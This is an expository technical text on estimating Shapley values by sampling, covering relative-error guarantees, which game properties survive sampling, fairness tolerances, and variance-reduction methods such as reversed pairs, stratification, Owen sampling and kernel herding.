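Relative guarantees are possible in games where a player's value cannot be tiny compared with the player's largest contribution. Computer scientists look for a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS). *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) gives the standard definition of an FPRAS as an algorithm that achieves a chosen error with probability at least 1 − d, in time polynomial in the input size, 1/error and log(1/d). The error may be additive or relative, so a game can have an additive scheme but no relative one.

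One such class is the supermodular games that Liben-Nowell and colleagues studied, where neither a coalition's worth nor a player's marginal contribution falls as the coalition grows. Exact values are still hard to compute there, as *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) points out. A player in such a game contributes most when arriving last, which happens in 1/n of the orders. No contribution is negative, so the exact value is at least 1/n of the largest contribution. A quantity that lies between 0 and nφᵢ and averages φᵢ has a variance of at most (n − 1)φᵢ². Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound then limit the chance that any player's relative error reaches f to

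n(n − 1)/(m f²).

Liben-Nowell and colleagues set m to 4n(n − 1)/f², which makes this chance at most 1/4. To reduce it further, they repeat the whole procedure, take each player's median estimate and rescale the results so that they add up correctly. With 51 players and f = 0.05, one run takes about 4.1 million orders. Hoeffding's inequality shows that a single run of about 4 million orders is enough to reduce the chance of failure to 5%, so no repetition is needed.

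The same argument applies when a player's contribution shrinks as the coalition grows but is never negative, because the player then contributes most when arriving first. For the welfare games in *Fair Division by Contribution*, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a number of sampled orders proportional to n² ln(2n/d) is enough for the error bound to hold for all players at once.

*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) applies the scheme for supermodular games to research assessment in Italy, where the players are researchers and a coalition's worth is the best total score its members can get from their publications. The paper calls these games supermodular, but it also states that a researcher's marginal contribution shrinks as the coalition grows, which is the opposite property. The guarantee still holds because the argument also works in reverse. However, it requires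 many sampled orders. The paper sets their number, m, to n(n − 1)/(d f²), which is about 8 billion for 1,000 researchers with f and d both at 0.05.

Some games fit neither pattern but still have a lower limit on the values. In a matching game, the players are points in a network, and a coalition is worth the largest total weight of links that pair off its members, each in at most one pair. A player can add at most the weight of their heaviest link. They add exactly that much when the player at the other end arrives first and they arrive second, which happens with probability 1/(n(n − 1)). *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) uses this limit to prove a relative guarantee. Its algorithm checks whether the player's value is zero before sampling.

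Jimbo and Matsui prove a similar result for customers who share the cost of a network connecting them to a common source. They first had to change the game, because a customer's exact share in the original game can be zero, and any other estimate then has an infinite relative error. Suppose that connecting customer 1 to the source costs 1, connecting customer 2 costs 4, and linking the two costs 2. Customer 1 adds 1 to the total cost when arriving first, but reduces it from 4 to 3 when arriving second, because customer 2 can then connect through customer 1. Customer 1's exact share is the average of these two contributions, which is zero.

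Jimbo and Matsui therefore define a coalition's worth as the amount its members save by building a network together instead of connecting separately. In this game no contribution is negative, and the two customers each get a value of 1. If every link costs either 0 or 1, a player who ever saves anything has a value of at least 1/(n(n − 1)), which follows from considering the first two arrivals, as in matching games. The result extends to other link costs because any such game is a weighted sum of games with costs of 0 and 1. Subtracting a customer's estimated saving from the cost of connecting alone gives an estimate of that customer's cost share, but the relative guarantee applies only to the saving.

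For link costs of 0 and 1, the proof requires n²(n − 1)⁴ ln(2/d)/(2f²) orders per player, where n is the number of players, f is the relative error and d is the failure probability. With ten players, a relative error of 10% and a failure probability of 25%, that is about 68 million orders, whereas exact calculation takes 1,024 evaluations. At that accuracy, sampling with this guarantee needs fewer evaluations than exact calculation only with 45 players or more. The formula covers the worst case, so a much smaller sample may be accurate enough in practice.

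Database researchers have studied the same question for games whose players are facts in a database, where a coalition is worth 1 if a yes-or-no query is true of those facts. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) defines a query as having the "gap property" if every fact's value is either zero or at least one over a polynomial in the size of the database. An additive guarantee then becomes a relative one, since an additive error of f times the smallest non-zero value is a relative error of at most f. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) proves that this conversion works for every fixed conjunctive query, which asks whether the database contains facts that jointly meet a list of conditions.

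The guarantee may not hold if a query can also require certain facts to be absent. Adding a fact can then make the query true or make it false, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do for customer 1. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* describes a query of this kind that has no relative scheme under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Permutation sampling still gives an additive guarantee for that query, because each contribution is −1, 0 or 1 and Hoeffding's inequality applies as before.

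## Which properties of the Shapley value survive sampling

Exact Shapley values always satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and linearity, but estimates may not. With permutation sampling, all of these except symmetry hold exactly in every sample, however few permutations it contains, while symmetry holds only on average.

### Three properties that hold exactly

Efficiency holds because the intermediate worths cancel along each order, leaving a total of v(N) − v(∅). In the earlier sample of three orders from the glove game, the estimates of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 add up to exactly 1, although two of them are wrong, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual estimates are accurate.

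Sampling preserves the null player property. If a player D without a glove joins the glove game, D never changes a coalition's worth, so D adds 0 in every order and D's estimate is exactly 0. However, an estimate of 0 does not prove that a player is null, since C also got an estimate of 0 while owning a useful glove.

The null player property also requires v to return the same worth every time it evaluates the same coalition. Suppose the players are data points and each evaluation trains a model from a random initialization. Adding a useless data point can then change the model's accuracy by chance, which gives that point a small positive or negative estimated value.

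Linearity holds exactly if the games use the same orders. Take the three simpler games that make up the glove game. In each of them, the last required player to arrive adds 1. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB give these estimates:

| Game | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires A and B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Requires A and C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Requires all three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First two rows minus the third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

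The last row matches the direct estimates for the glove game, including their errors. If the third game used the orders ABC, ACB and BAC instead, its estimates for A, B and C would be 0, 1/3 and 2/3. C's combined estimate would then be −1/3, even though adding a glove can never lower a coalition's worth.

### Symmetry holds only on average

B and C own identical gloves, but their estimates from the sample are 1/3 and 0. Only 88 of the 216 equally likely samples of three orders give them the same estimate.

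Sampling more orders narrows the gap between the two estimates but makes exact ties rarer. With 1,000 orders, the difference has a standard error of about 0.018, roughly a tenth of the exact value both estimates approximate, and the chance of a tie is about 2%.

A user who knows that two players are interchangeable can average their estimates, which restores symmetry without changing the total. But when v is a black box, proving that two players are interchangeable can require checking exponentially many coalitions.

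For voting games, a better solution is Ushioda and colleagues' method, which shares each order's credit among the heaviest voters. They prove that voters with equal exact values get equal estimates in every sample. The method also never ranks a weaker voter above a stronger one. In their example, four voters have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and the quota is 50. The middle two both have an exact value of 1/4, despite their different weights. Depending on the order drawn, the method gives all the credit to the heaviest voter, splits it equally among the top three, or splits it equally among all four. The middle two voters therefore always get the same amount. Efficiency and the null player property also hold exactly, because each order's credit totals 1 and a voter without power never receives any.

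### The properties under other estimators

Other sampling methods preserve different properties. Some draw a separate set of player orders to estimate each player's value. Others sample coalitions and use each coalition's worth in every player's estimate, through either a reweighted average or a regression.

KernelSHAP, the best-known regression method, fits one number per player to the sampled worths, under the constraint that the numbers add up to v(N) − v(∅) (Covert and Lee, 2021, *Improving KernelSHAP*). Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a surrogate made of decision trees, compute its exact Shapley values and use a reweighted average to correct for the difference between the surrogate and v. The result is unbiased if the trees are fitted and corrected on different coalitions (cross-fitting).

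| Estimator | Efficiency | Null player | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared orders | Exact: contributions cancel along each order | Exact: every contribution is 0 | On average: one of two equal players can get better positions | Exact if both games use the same orders |
| Separate orders per player | On average: contributions from different orders do not cancel | Exact: every contribution is 0 | On average: equal players have different orders | Exact if each player keeps the same orders in both games |
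| Reweighted coalition average | Exact if the empty and full coalitions have their fixed weights, otherwise on average | On average: coalitions with and without the player may not balance | On average: one of two equal players can be in better coalitions | Exact with the same coalitions: the weights do not depend on v |
| Constrained regression | Exact: the constraint fixes the total | Not exact: the fit can assign other players' joint effects to a null player | On average: the sampling treats equal players alike | Exact with the same coalitions, if the fit has no penalty term |
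| Tree-based surrogate with correction | Exact under the same condition as the reweighted average | On average, with cross-fitting: trees can split on a null player by chance | On average, with cross-fitting: trees can split on only one of two equal players | On average, with cross-fitting: trees fitted to a sum of games differ from the sum of separately fitted trees |

The efficiency entry for reweighted averages follows from Witter and colleagues' formula. Each sampled coalition's worth counts positively for its members and negatively for everyone else. For any coalition other than the empty and full ones, these weights add up to zero, so only the empty and full coalitions affect the total of the estimates. If the program evaluates both once and gives them their exact weights, the total is always right. If it draws them at random like the others, the total varies with how often they come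 up.

The same formula explains why null players get non-zero estimates. In the glove game with D, the coalition {A, B, D} raises D's estimate and {A, B} lowers it. The two effects cancel only if the sample contains both coalitions in the right proportions.

Some methods separately average the worth of sampled coalitions with and without a player. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a correction for how often each group happens to be sampled. Separate averaging gives every player exactly zero when all coalitions have the same worth, as long as both groups appear in the sample. But because the group sizes are random, the weights no longer cancel in the total, so efficiency is lost.

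### The cost of repairing the total

If the estimates do not add up correctly, the simplest repair is to divide the shortfall equally among the players. Suppose a program draws three separate orders for each player in the glove game with D. It has about a 15% chance of estimating 2/3 for A and 0 for everyone else. The total is then 1/3 too low, so each player gets an extra 1/12:

| | A | B | C | D |
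|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Estimate before repair | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After equal division | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| After proportional rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D, who owns nothing, now gets as much as each owner of a right glove. Equal division still halves the sum of the squared errors, from 1/18 to 1/36. It cannot increase that sum in any game, because it moves the estimates to the nearest set of values with the correct total.

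Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP includes this repair. It subtracts the same correction from every player's value, because the method treats all players alike before it draws any coalitions. In the original KernelSHAP, the correction depends on the sampled coalitions and can differ between players.

Proportional rescaling multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so null players stay at zero. In the example, however, it assigns the entire total to A. It fails if the estimates sum to zero, and it can greatly magnify errors when positive and negative estimates nearly cancel. It also breaks linearity, because the factor differs from game to game.

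Sharing the same orders among all players avoids the need for a repair, and it also takes fewer evaluations.

### Fairness within a tolerance

When people use Shapley values to price data, sampling can break symmetry and give two identical data points different prices. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* by duplicating 50 training points. A point and its copy have equal exact Shapley values, so any gap between their estimates is sampling error. A coalition's worth was the test accuracy of a classifier trained on it. Each method started with 20 contributions per data point and then sampled another 2,000 in total.

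Zhou and colleagues counted the pairs whose estimates differed by more than a set tolerance. Their new algorithm consistently left fewer such pairs than plain Monte Carlo sampling and the other existing methods.

They then define weaker properties that an estimate can realistically satisfy. Let f be the permitted relative error and e the permitted additive error, so that player i's estimate may differ from φᵢ by up to f|φᵢ| + e.

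- Null player: if a player's exact value is zero, the estimate is within e of zero.
- Symmetry: if two players have equal exact values, their estimates differ by at most the sum of their permitted errors.
- Desirability: suppose player i adds at least as much as player j to every coalition, and more to at least one. Player i's estimate may then fall below player j's, but by less than the sum of their permitted errors.

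Estimates have "probably approximate Shapley fairness" if all three properties hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − d. All three hold whenever every estimate is within its permitted error, so any error bound that covers all players at once already guarantees this fairness.

To measure how close an estimate is to meeting the requirement, Zhou and colleagues define a fidelity score:

fidelity score of player i = (|φᵢ| + t)² / Var(φ̂ᵢ), where t = e/f.

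The permitted error is f(|φᵢ| + t), so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that player i's estimate exceeds it is at most 1/(f² × the player's score). If F is the lowest score among the n players, the probability that at least one estimate exceeds its permitted error is at most n/(f²F).

The tolerance t is for players whose exact value is zero but whose contributions vary. Without it, they would score zero no matter how many orders the program sampled. In tests on two datasets, a tolerance of 0.001 gave rank correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.55 between the score and a measure of accuracy. A poorly chosen tolerance made the correlation negative on one of the datasets.

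### Sampling the least certain player

Zhou and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm that always samples the next contribution for the player with the lowest fidelity score. In the glove game with t = 0, each sampled contribution raises A's score by 2 but raises B's and C's by 1/5. For a relative error of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, every score must reach 6,000, which takes 3,000 contributions for A and 30,000 each for B and C. The greedy algorithm therefore needs 63,000 contributions, while sampling the same number for every player would take 90,000.

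For a fixed budget and a fixed way of drawing orders, the greedy rule provably makes the lowest score as high as possible. The full algorithm also learns which coalition sizes tend to produce large contributions, samples those sizes more often and reweights the results to compensate. The parameter α moves the learned sampling frequencies closer to equal.

The proof uses the true scores, but these depend on the exact values and variances, so the algorithm has to estimate them, and the estimates can be far off. In the election with 51 equal voters, suppose the algorithm starts with 20 shared orders, as in the test with copied data points. Each order has only one pivotal voter, so at least 31 voters are never pivotal. Their estimated variance is zero, which makes their estimated score infinite. As written, the algorithm would never sample them again, leaving their estimated Shapley values at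 0 instead of 1/51.

The algorithm did better in the published tests, which involved data providers, participants in collaborative training and input features. The table compares it at α = 5 with plain sampling. Each method used 1,300 contributions, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Test | Players | Average relative error: plain | Average relative error: greedy | Pairs in the wrong order: plain | Pairs in the wrong order: greedy |
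|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 10 | 3.9% | 2.1% | 1.8 of 45 | 0.6 of 45 |
| Hotel reviews | 10 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 6.6 of 45 | 1.8 of 45 |
| Wine classification | 7 | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.2 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

With α = 0, the algorithm relies entirely on the learned frequencies, and its error in the credit card test rose to 10%, well above that of plain sampling.

The comparison also favors the greedy algorithm because it counts contributions instead of evaluations and uses each order for only one player. If plain sampling shared orders across players, it would get more than twice as many contributions from the same number of evaluations, which would reduce its error by about a third under the square-root law. This would erase the greedy algorithm's advantage in the wine test, but not in the other two. The games in these tests are also small enough not to need sampling.

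A separate test used 20 data points with values close to zero from a breast cancer dataset. The total error on these points was 0.014 (standard error 0.004) with the greedy algorithm at α = 5 and 0.021 (standard error 0.003) with plain sampling, so the difference may be due to chance.

### The budget is not linear in the number of players

Zhou and colleagues calculate how many contributions are enough for their fairness guarantee. If all players share the same orders, the total is proportional to n²/(f²d). If each player has separate orders, the estimates are independent and the total is proportional to

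n / ( f² × (1 − (1 − d)^(1/n)) ).

This second budget is also quadratic in n, although they describe it as linear. For large n, the expression 1 − (1 − d)^(1/n) in the denominator is close to ln(1/(1 − d))/n, so doubling the number of players roughly halves it.

With d = 0.05, and without the factors that both formulas share, the budgets are:

| Players | Separate orders | Shared orders |
|---|---|---|
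| 10 | 1,955 | 2,000 |
| 100 | about 195,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | about 19.5 million | 20 million |

Independence saves only about 2.5% of the contributions, far less than the extra evaluations that separate orders require.

If the range of the contributions and the permitted errors stay fixed, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the total number of samples for dependent estimates needs to grow only as n ln(2n/d). Keeping each of the n estimates within its permitted error is enough to cover every pair of players. Zhou and colleagues suggest that quadratic growth "seems necessary" because there are about n² pairs to compare, but that growth comes from using Chebyshev's inequality.

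### When the total matters

Zhou and colleagues leave efficiency out of their definition of fairness. They argue that efficiency is hard to verify in machine learning, and that dividing up a total makes little sense when the players are input features. The omission is reasonable if the values only serve to rank data points, for example to find mislabelled ones, because a ranking does not depend on the total.

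Checking efficiency takes only two evaluations, v(N) and v(∅), which permutation sampling needs anyway, so the claim that efficiency is hard to verify is less convincing.

Efficiency is essential when the values determine payments. *From Points to Coalitions* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) divides a data marketplace's revenue among five sellers. Its method groups similar data points, estimates each group's value and divides that value within the group. The table lists the total of the sellers' shares as 1, but the new method's shares are 0.25, 0.27, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22, which add up to 1.10. Rounding can account for at most 0.025 of the difference. A marketplace that used these shares to divide $100,000 in revenue would owe its sellers $110,000. The Monte Carlo method's shares in the same table do add up to 1.

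### A deterministic alternative

A deterministic approximation can preserve symmetry exactly. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) presents one for classifiers that label a query by a vote among the K closest training points, with closer points getting more weight. The players are the training points, and a coalition is worth 1 if its vote gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. When the weights can take only a few values, computing the exact Shapley values becomes a counting problem that takes time proportional to the square of the number of training points.

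The approximation saves time by leaving out the parts of the count that involve training points beyond a chosen rank in distance from the query. Wang and colleagues prove that the approximate value never has the wrong sign and is never further from zero than the exact value, so a null player gets exactly zero. They also prove symmetry. They do not claim efficiency, and cutting off the count generally changes the sum of the values. Permutation sampling also satisfies the null player property, but it preserves efficiency rather than symmetry.

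The error limit always holds, whereas a Monte Carlo bound can fail with some small probability. But the limit can be very loose. With 10,000 training points, K = 5 and a cutoff at the 100th closest point, it allows an error of about 0.05 per point, while an equal share of a total worth of 1 would be only 0.0001.

The approximation nevertheless worked well in most tests of finding mislabelled data. The tests measured how often a mislabelled point ranked below a correctly labelled one. On nine of the 13 datasets, the approximate values scored higher than the exact ones or within 0.01 of them. They scored noticeably lower on the other four, with the largest drop on a fraud dataset, from 0.75 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method does well because it preserves symmetry and the null player property. The tests cannot confirm this because they did not include an equally accurate approximation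 without those properties.

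## What is proved about drawing joining orders more evenly

Independent random orders can be badly balanced. In the glove game, a sample of three orders has a 1 in 27 chance of putting A first every time, which makes A's estimate zero. Drawing more orders reduces such errors only slowly, by the square-root law. Several methods instead choose orders or coalitions that balance one another, and still average marginal contributions.

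### Reversed pairs

The simplest method uses each sampled order twice, once forwards and once backwards, so a player who came early also comes late. Statisticians call this antithetic sampling, and *Assessing Antithetic Sampling for Approximating Shapley, Banzhaf, and Owen Values* (2023) notes that it is popular in machine learning. The estimate remains unbiased because the reverse of a random order is equally likely to be any of the n! orders. Efficiency also holds, as it does whenever all players share the same orders.

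The six orders of the glove game form three reversed pairs:

| Pair | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and CBA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ACB and BCA | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BAC and CAB | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two independent orders, the variance of the estimate is 1/9 for A and 5/72 for B. Using an order and its reverse instead lowers the variance to 1/18 for both, a reduction of half for A and a fifth for B.

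In general, let ρ be the correlation between a player's contribution in an order and in its reverse. If m orders form m/2 reversed pairs, the variance of the estimate is

s²(1 + ρ)/m,

where s² is the variance of a single contribution. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, pairing therefore helps only if the correlation is negative. In the glove game, ρ is −1/2 for A and −1/5 for B.

The best case, ρ = −1, occurs in the highway game. In this game, a coalition earns the income from the highways between its member cities. When a city joins, it adds the income from the highways that connect it to cities already present. In the reversed order, it adds the income from the rest of its highways. These two amounts always average to half the income from all the city's highways, so a single pair of orders gives every city its exact Shapley value.

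The worst case is ρ = +1, which occurs in the election with 51 equal voters. The pivotal voter is 26th in an order and also 26th in its reverse, so the second order adds no information, and the variance is twice that of the same number of independent orders. The same happens in any majority vote where ties are impossible, even if the voters have different weights, because a voter who is pivotal when one group has arrived first is also pivotal when the remaining voters have arrived first instead.

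### Learned pairs

Orders can be paired in ways other than reversal. Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, use trial orders to learn a better partner for each order. They prove that the average converges to the exact value under any one-to-one pairing rule, because the partner of a random order is itself a random order.

Their algorithm works on one player at a time:

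1. Draw some trial orders and record the player's contribution in each.
2. For every two positions, swap the players in those positions in all the trial orders. Measure how the player's new contributions vary with the old ones.
3. Choose the swap with the lowest covariance, then the next lowest that involves neither of those positions, and so on.
4. Draw new random orders, apply all the chosen swaps to each one to get its partner, and average the contributions from both.

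The best swaps can differ between players. In the glove game, swapping the last two positions works as well as reversal for B, but it doubles A's variance because A contributes the same amount before and after the swap. Reversal likewise doubles the variance for the 51 voters.

Learning the swaps also requires computing about m₁n²/6 contributions for n players and m₁ trial orders. With 100 players and 100 trial orders, that is about 167,000 contributions before the method starts estimating a single player's value. If the learned correlation is −0.5, the method beats independent sampling only when the total budget for that player exceeds about 333,000 contributions.

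In some games, no pairing can reduce the variance much. Illés and Kerényi show that if a player always contributes 0 or 1 and has an exact value p of at most 1/2, the correlation cannot be lower than −p/(1 − p). For one of the 51 voters, this limit is −1/50, so even the best pairing reduces the variance by only 2%. If p is above 1/2, the limit is −(1 − p)/p. Reversal reaches both limits in the glove game, so no other pairing can do better.

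Larger gains are possible when contributions vary more symmetrically. One of Illés and Kerényi's test games has 100 customers in a ring around a source. Connecting a customer to the source costs 101, and connecting two neighbours costs 1. A customer adds 101 to the total cost if neither neighbour has joined yet and 1 if one has. If both have joined, the customer usually links two separate groups, which saves one connection to the source and changes the total by 1 + 1 − 101 = −99.

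Reversing the order exchanges "neither" and "both", so a customer's two contributions nearly always average 1. They average 51 if the customer comes first or last. The correlation between the two contributions is −0.985, which reduces the variance by about 98.5%. The learning algorithm reached a correlation of only −0.93 after 9,500 trial orders. Reversal therefore does better in this game without any learning, and it works for all players at once.

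### Sampling each position separately

Much of the variation in a player's contribution can come from the player's position in the order. Stratified sampling removes this variation by sampling each position, or stratum, separately and averaging the results with equal weights.

In the glove game, A adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second or third, whatever the order of the others. One sample from each position therefore gives A's exact value, (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. B adds 0 if it joins first or third. When B joins second, it adds 1 if A joined first and 0 if C did. One sample from each position gives B's estimate a variance of 1/36, compared with 5/108 for three independently drawn orders.

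In the election with 51 equal voters, where reversed pairs do badly, one sample from each position also gives a voter's exact value, because the voter's contribution depends only on position. In any game, taking equal numbers of independent samples from all positions gives a variance no higher than that of plain sampling with the same total number of samples. The two variances are equal if the player's average contribution is the same in every position.

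Equal numbers are not usually the best choice. Under a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, the number of samples from each stratum should be proportional to its weight times the standard deviation within it. All positions have the same weight here, so only the standard deviation matters. For B, every sample should go to second place, apart from one each to establish the contributions in first and third place. Leaving those two aside, the variance of B's estimate from m contributions is:

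| How the m contributions are chosen | Variance |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 5/(36m) |
| Equal numbers from each position | 3/(36m) |
| All from second place | 1/(36m) |

The user rarely knows the standard deviations in advance and has to estimate them from a pilot sample. If the pilot draws two contributions from each position, B's two contributions in second place are equal half the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule assigns no further samples to the only position where B's contribution varies, so B's estimate stays at 0 or 1/3.

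The pilot sample also grows with the square of the number of players. With two contributions for each player in each position, it needs at least 2n² contributions for n players, or 22,898 for each prediction when a model has 107 features. Mitchell and colleagues left stratified sampling out of their tests on models with 90 and 107 features for this reason.

Choosing positions separately for each player also means that players can no longer share orders, which roughly doubles the number of evaluations per contribution.

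Rotating an order avoids this drawback. The first player moves to the end, and this repeats until the original order returns. The resulting n orders put every player in every position once. The earlier sample of ABC, BCA and CAB is one such set, which is why A's estimate was exact. Rotation preserves efficiency and gives unbiased estimates, but it cannot give one position more samples than another. It also makes the samples from different positions dependent, so a lower variance is no longer guaranteed.

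### A bound for stratified sampling

Maleki and colleagues avoid pilot samples by using limits on the range of a player's contributions in each position. They consider games in which a coalition's worth per member lies between two known numbers, a and b. A player's contributions in position k then have a range of at most 2(b − a)k, so they can vary more in later positions. Maleki and colleagues make the number of samples for position k proportional to k^(2/3) and argue that this gives a better error bound than plain sampling.

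The argument mistakenly drops a factor of √n when it simplifies the bound using an inequality between two kinds of average. It also adds up the largest likely error from every position, as if all the errors had the same sign. With ten players, the corrected bound is at least 65% larger than the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for plain sampling.

Stratification does improve the bound if Hoeffding's inequality is applied directly to the final estimate. With the number of samples from each position proportional to its range, the error is at most

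r̄ × √(ln(2/d)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − d, where r̄ is the average of the ranges in the n positions. For plain sampling, the same formula contains the overall range r, which is never smaller than r̄. In the games that Maleki and colleagues consider, the limit on r̄ is (b − a)(n + 1), compared with 2(b − a)n for r. Stratification therefore roughly halves the error bound in a large game, so a given guarantee takes about a quarter as many contributions.

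### Owen's integral

Another method replaces positions with arrival times. Each player arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others, so all joining orders are equally likely. If player i arrives at time q, each other player is already present with probability q.

Let gᵢ(q) be player i's average contribution when every other player is present independently with probability q. Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that the Shapley value is the average of this function over all arrival times:

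φᵢ = ∫₀¹ gᵢ(q) dq.

The formula agrees with the one based on coalitions. A particular coalition of s other players is present with probability qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ, which integrates over q from 0 to 1 to s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the coalition's usual weight. Owen derived the result from the multilinear extension of a game, which gives the average worth of a random coalition when each player has their own probability of being present.

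In the glove game, B adds 1 when A is present and C is absent, which has probability q(1 − q). The integral is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A adds 1 when at least one of B and C is present, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)², and the integral is 2/3.

*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turns the formula into an algorithm called Owen sampling. The algorithm draws a few random coalitions at each value of q on an evenly spaced grid and averages the resulting contributions. A second version also uses each coalition's complement among the other players, which corresponds to reversing an order.

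The fixed grid biases the estimates. For B, the function q(1 − q) is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1, and 1/4 at q = 1/2. Okhrati and Lipani's program weights all grid points equally, so B's average estimate is 1/12. Mitchell and colleagues use the trapezoid rule, which gives the two end points half the weight of the others and raises the average estimate to 1/8. Both averages are below the exact value of 1/6. The table gives the average estimates for all three players on this grid.

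| Weighting | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| Trapezoid rule | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| Simpson's rule | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Drawing more coalitions at each grid point does not remove the bias, but a finer grid reduces it. On an 11-point grid, B's average estimate is 10% too low with equal weights and 1% too low with the trapezoid rule.

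Simpson's rule weights the three points by 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. It has no bias here because it integrates quadratic functions exactly. In a game with n players, gᵢ(q) is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so a fixed grid is unbiased if the integration rule is exact for such polynomials. Gauss–Legendre integration achieves this with n/2 points, rounded up.

### Unbiased versions of Owen sampling

Okhrati and Lipani proved that their estimates converge to the exact values as both the grid and the number of samples grow, but they did not examine the bias at a fixed grid size. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) proves that this bias exists. In its example, a game with three players, a coalition wins if it has at least two members. Each player's exact value is 1/3, but Owen sampling with three grid points gives 1/6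 on average.

One remedy is to draw a new random q for each coalition. Pollmann and Staudacher prove that this is unbiased and equivalent to drawing a coalition directly with its Shapley weight. For each player, it therefore has the same variance as plain permutation sampling with the same number of contributions.

However, it needs slightly more evaluations. To get a contribution for every player, it evaluates the drawn coalition and the n coalitions that differ from it by one player, for a total of n + 1 evaluations, compared with n − 1 new ones for a joining order. It also loses efficiency, since the contributions from a draw may not add up to the value of the full coalition. If it draws {A} in the glove game, B and C each get a contribution of 1 for completing the pair, so the total is 2 instead of 1.

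Pollmann and Staudacher propose two stratified versions that are also unbiased:

- Stratified q: divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts, and draw one random q from each.
- Stratified coalition size: draw equal numbers of coalitions of every size, then average each player's contributions separately for each number of players already present.

Stratifying by coalition size provably gives a variance no higher than stratifying by q, provided each player gets close to the expected number of samples in every stratum. A narrow range of q makes some coalition sizes more likely but does not fix the size, so some variation between sizes remains.

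The tests covered a cost-sharing game with 100 players, a voting game with 50 voters and three prediction models with 8, 10 and 13 features. Although Owen sampling is biased, it had a lower mean squared error than the version with a random q. Mean squared error is variance plus squared bias, and the evenly spaced grid probably reduced the variance by more than the squared bias added. Stratifying q performed about as well as Owen sampling and is unbiased. Stratifying by coalition size had the lowest error in all five games.

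The winning method needs many evaluations when there are many players, because each player must have at least one sample for every coalition size and the players in each coalition are chosen at random. In the game with 100 players, most runs with fewer than 70,000 evaluations did not meet this requirement.

The tests did not include plain permutation sampling or reversed pairs, so they do not show whether the new methods improve on these. Pollmann and Staudacher conclude that Owen's formula offers no advantage for black-box games, because sampling coalitions directly does at least as well.

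### Spreading orders over the whole space

Reversed pairs balance two orders at a time, whereas Mitchell and colleagues try to spread an entire sample evenly over all n! orders. To do this, they measure how similar two orders are with the Mallows kernel, which falls exponentially as the number of pairs of players that the two orders place in opposite order rises.

Kernel herding builds the sample one order at a time, choosing the order with the lowest total similarity to those already in it. In the glove game, suppose it starts with ABC. The least similar order is the reverse, CBA. The other four orders then tie, and if the method picks BAC, its next choice is the reverse, CAB. The last two steps add ACB and BCA, so the sample contains every order once and the estimates are exact. Six independent draws include every order only about 1.5% of the time.

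Mitchell and colleagues give an error bound with two factors. The first is the sample's discrepancy, which measures how unevenly the sample covers the space of orders. A program can calculate it without evaluating v. The second factor measures how sharply the player's contribution varies between similar orders, which is generally unknown for a black-box game.

They state that the error of kernel herding shrinks in proportion to 1/m, instead of 1/√m for random sampling. Ten times as many orders would then give ten times the accuracy. The result has two conditions:

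- The similarity measure must be universal, meaning that it can represent any function of joining orders. The Mallows kernel is the only one of the three they consider that meets this condition.
- Each new order must be close enough to the best available choice. Searching all n! orders is impractical, so their program picks the best of 25 random candidates.

The rate also omits a constant that depends on the number of players, n. Bachrach and colleagues' lower bounds imply that no method can do much better than 1/√m in general, so this constant must grow very quickly with n. The measured discrepancies are consistent with this. With ten players, increasing the number of orders from 100 to 1,000 reduced the discrepancy from 0.059 to 0.013, a factor of 4.5. With 200 players, it fell from 0.084 to 0.026, a factor of 3.2, as expected from a 1/√m rate.

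Choosing the orders takes time because herding compares each candidate with every order already in the sample. With 200 players, choosing 1,000 orders took about four minutes. That is acceptable if each evaluation requires training a model, but not if it only requires adding up votes. A related method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, chooses the orders and gives them unequal weights. Its running time grows with the cube of m, and its weights need not add up to 1, so the estimated Shapley values may not add up to the total value, as efficiency requires.

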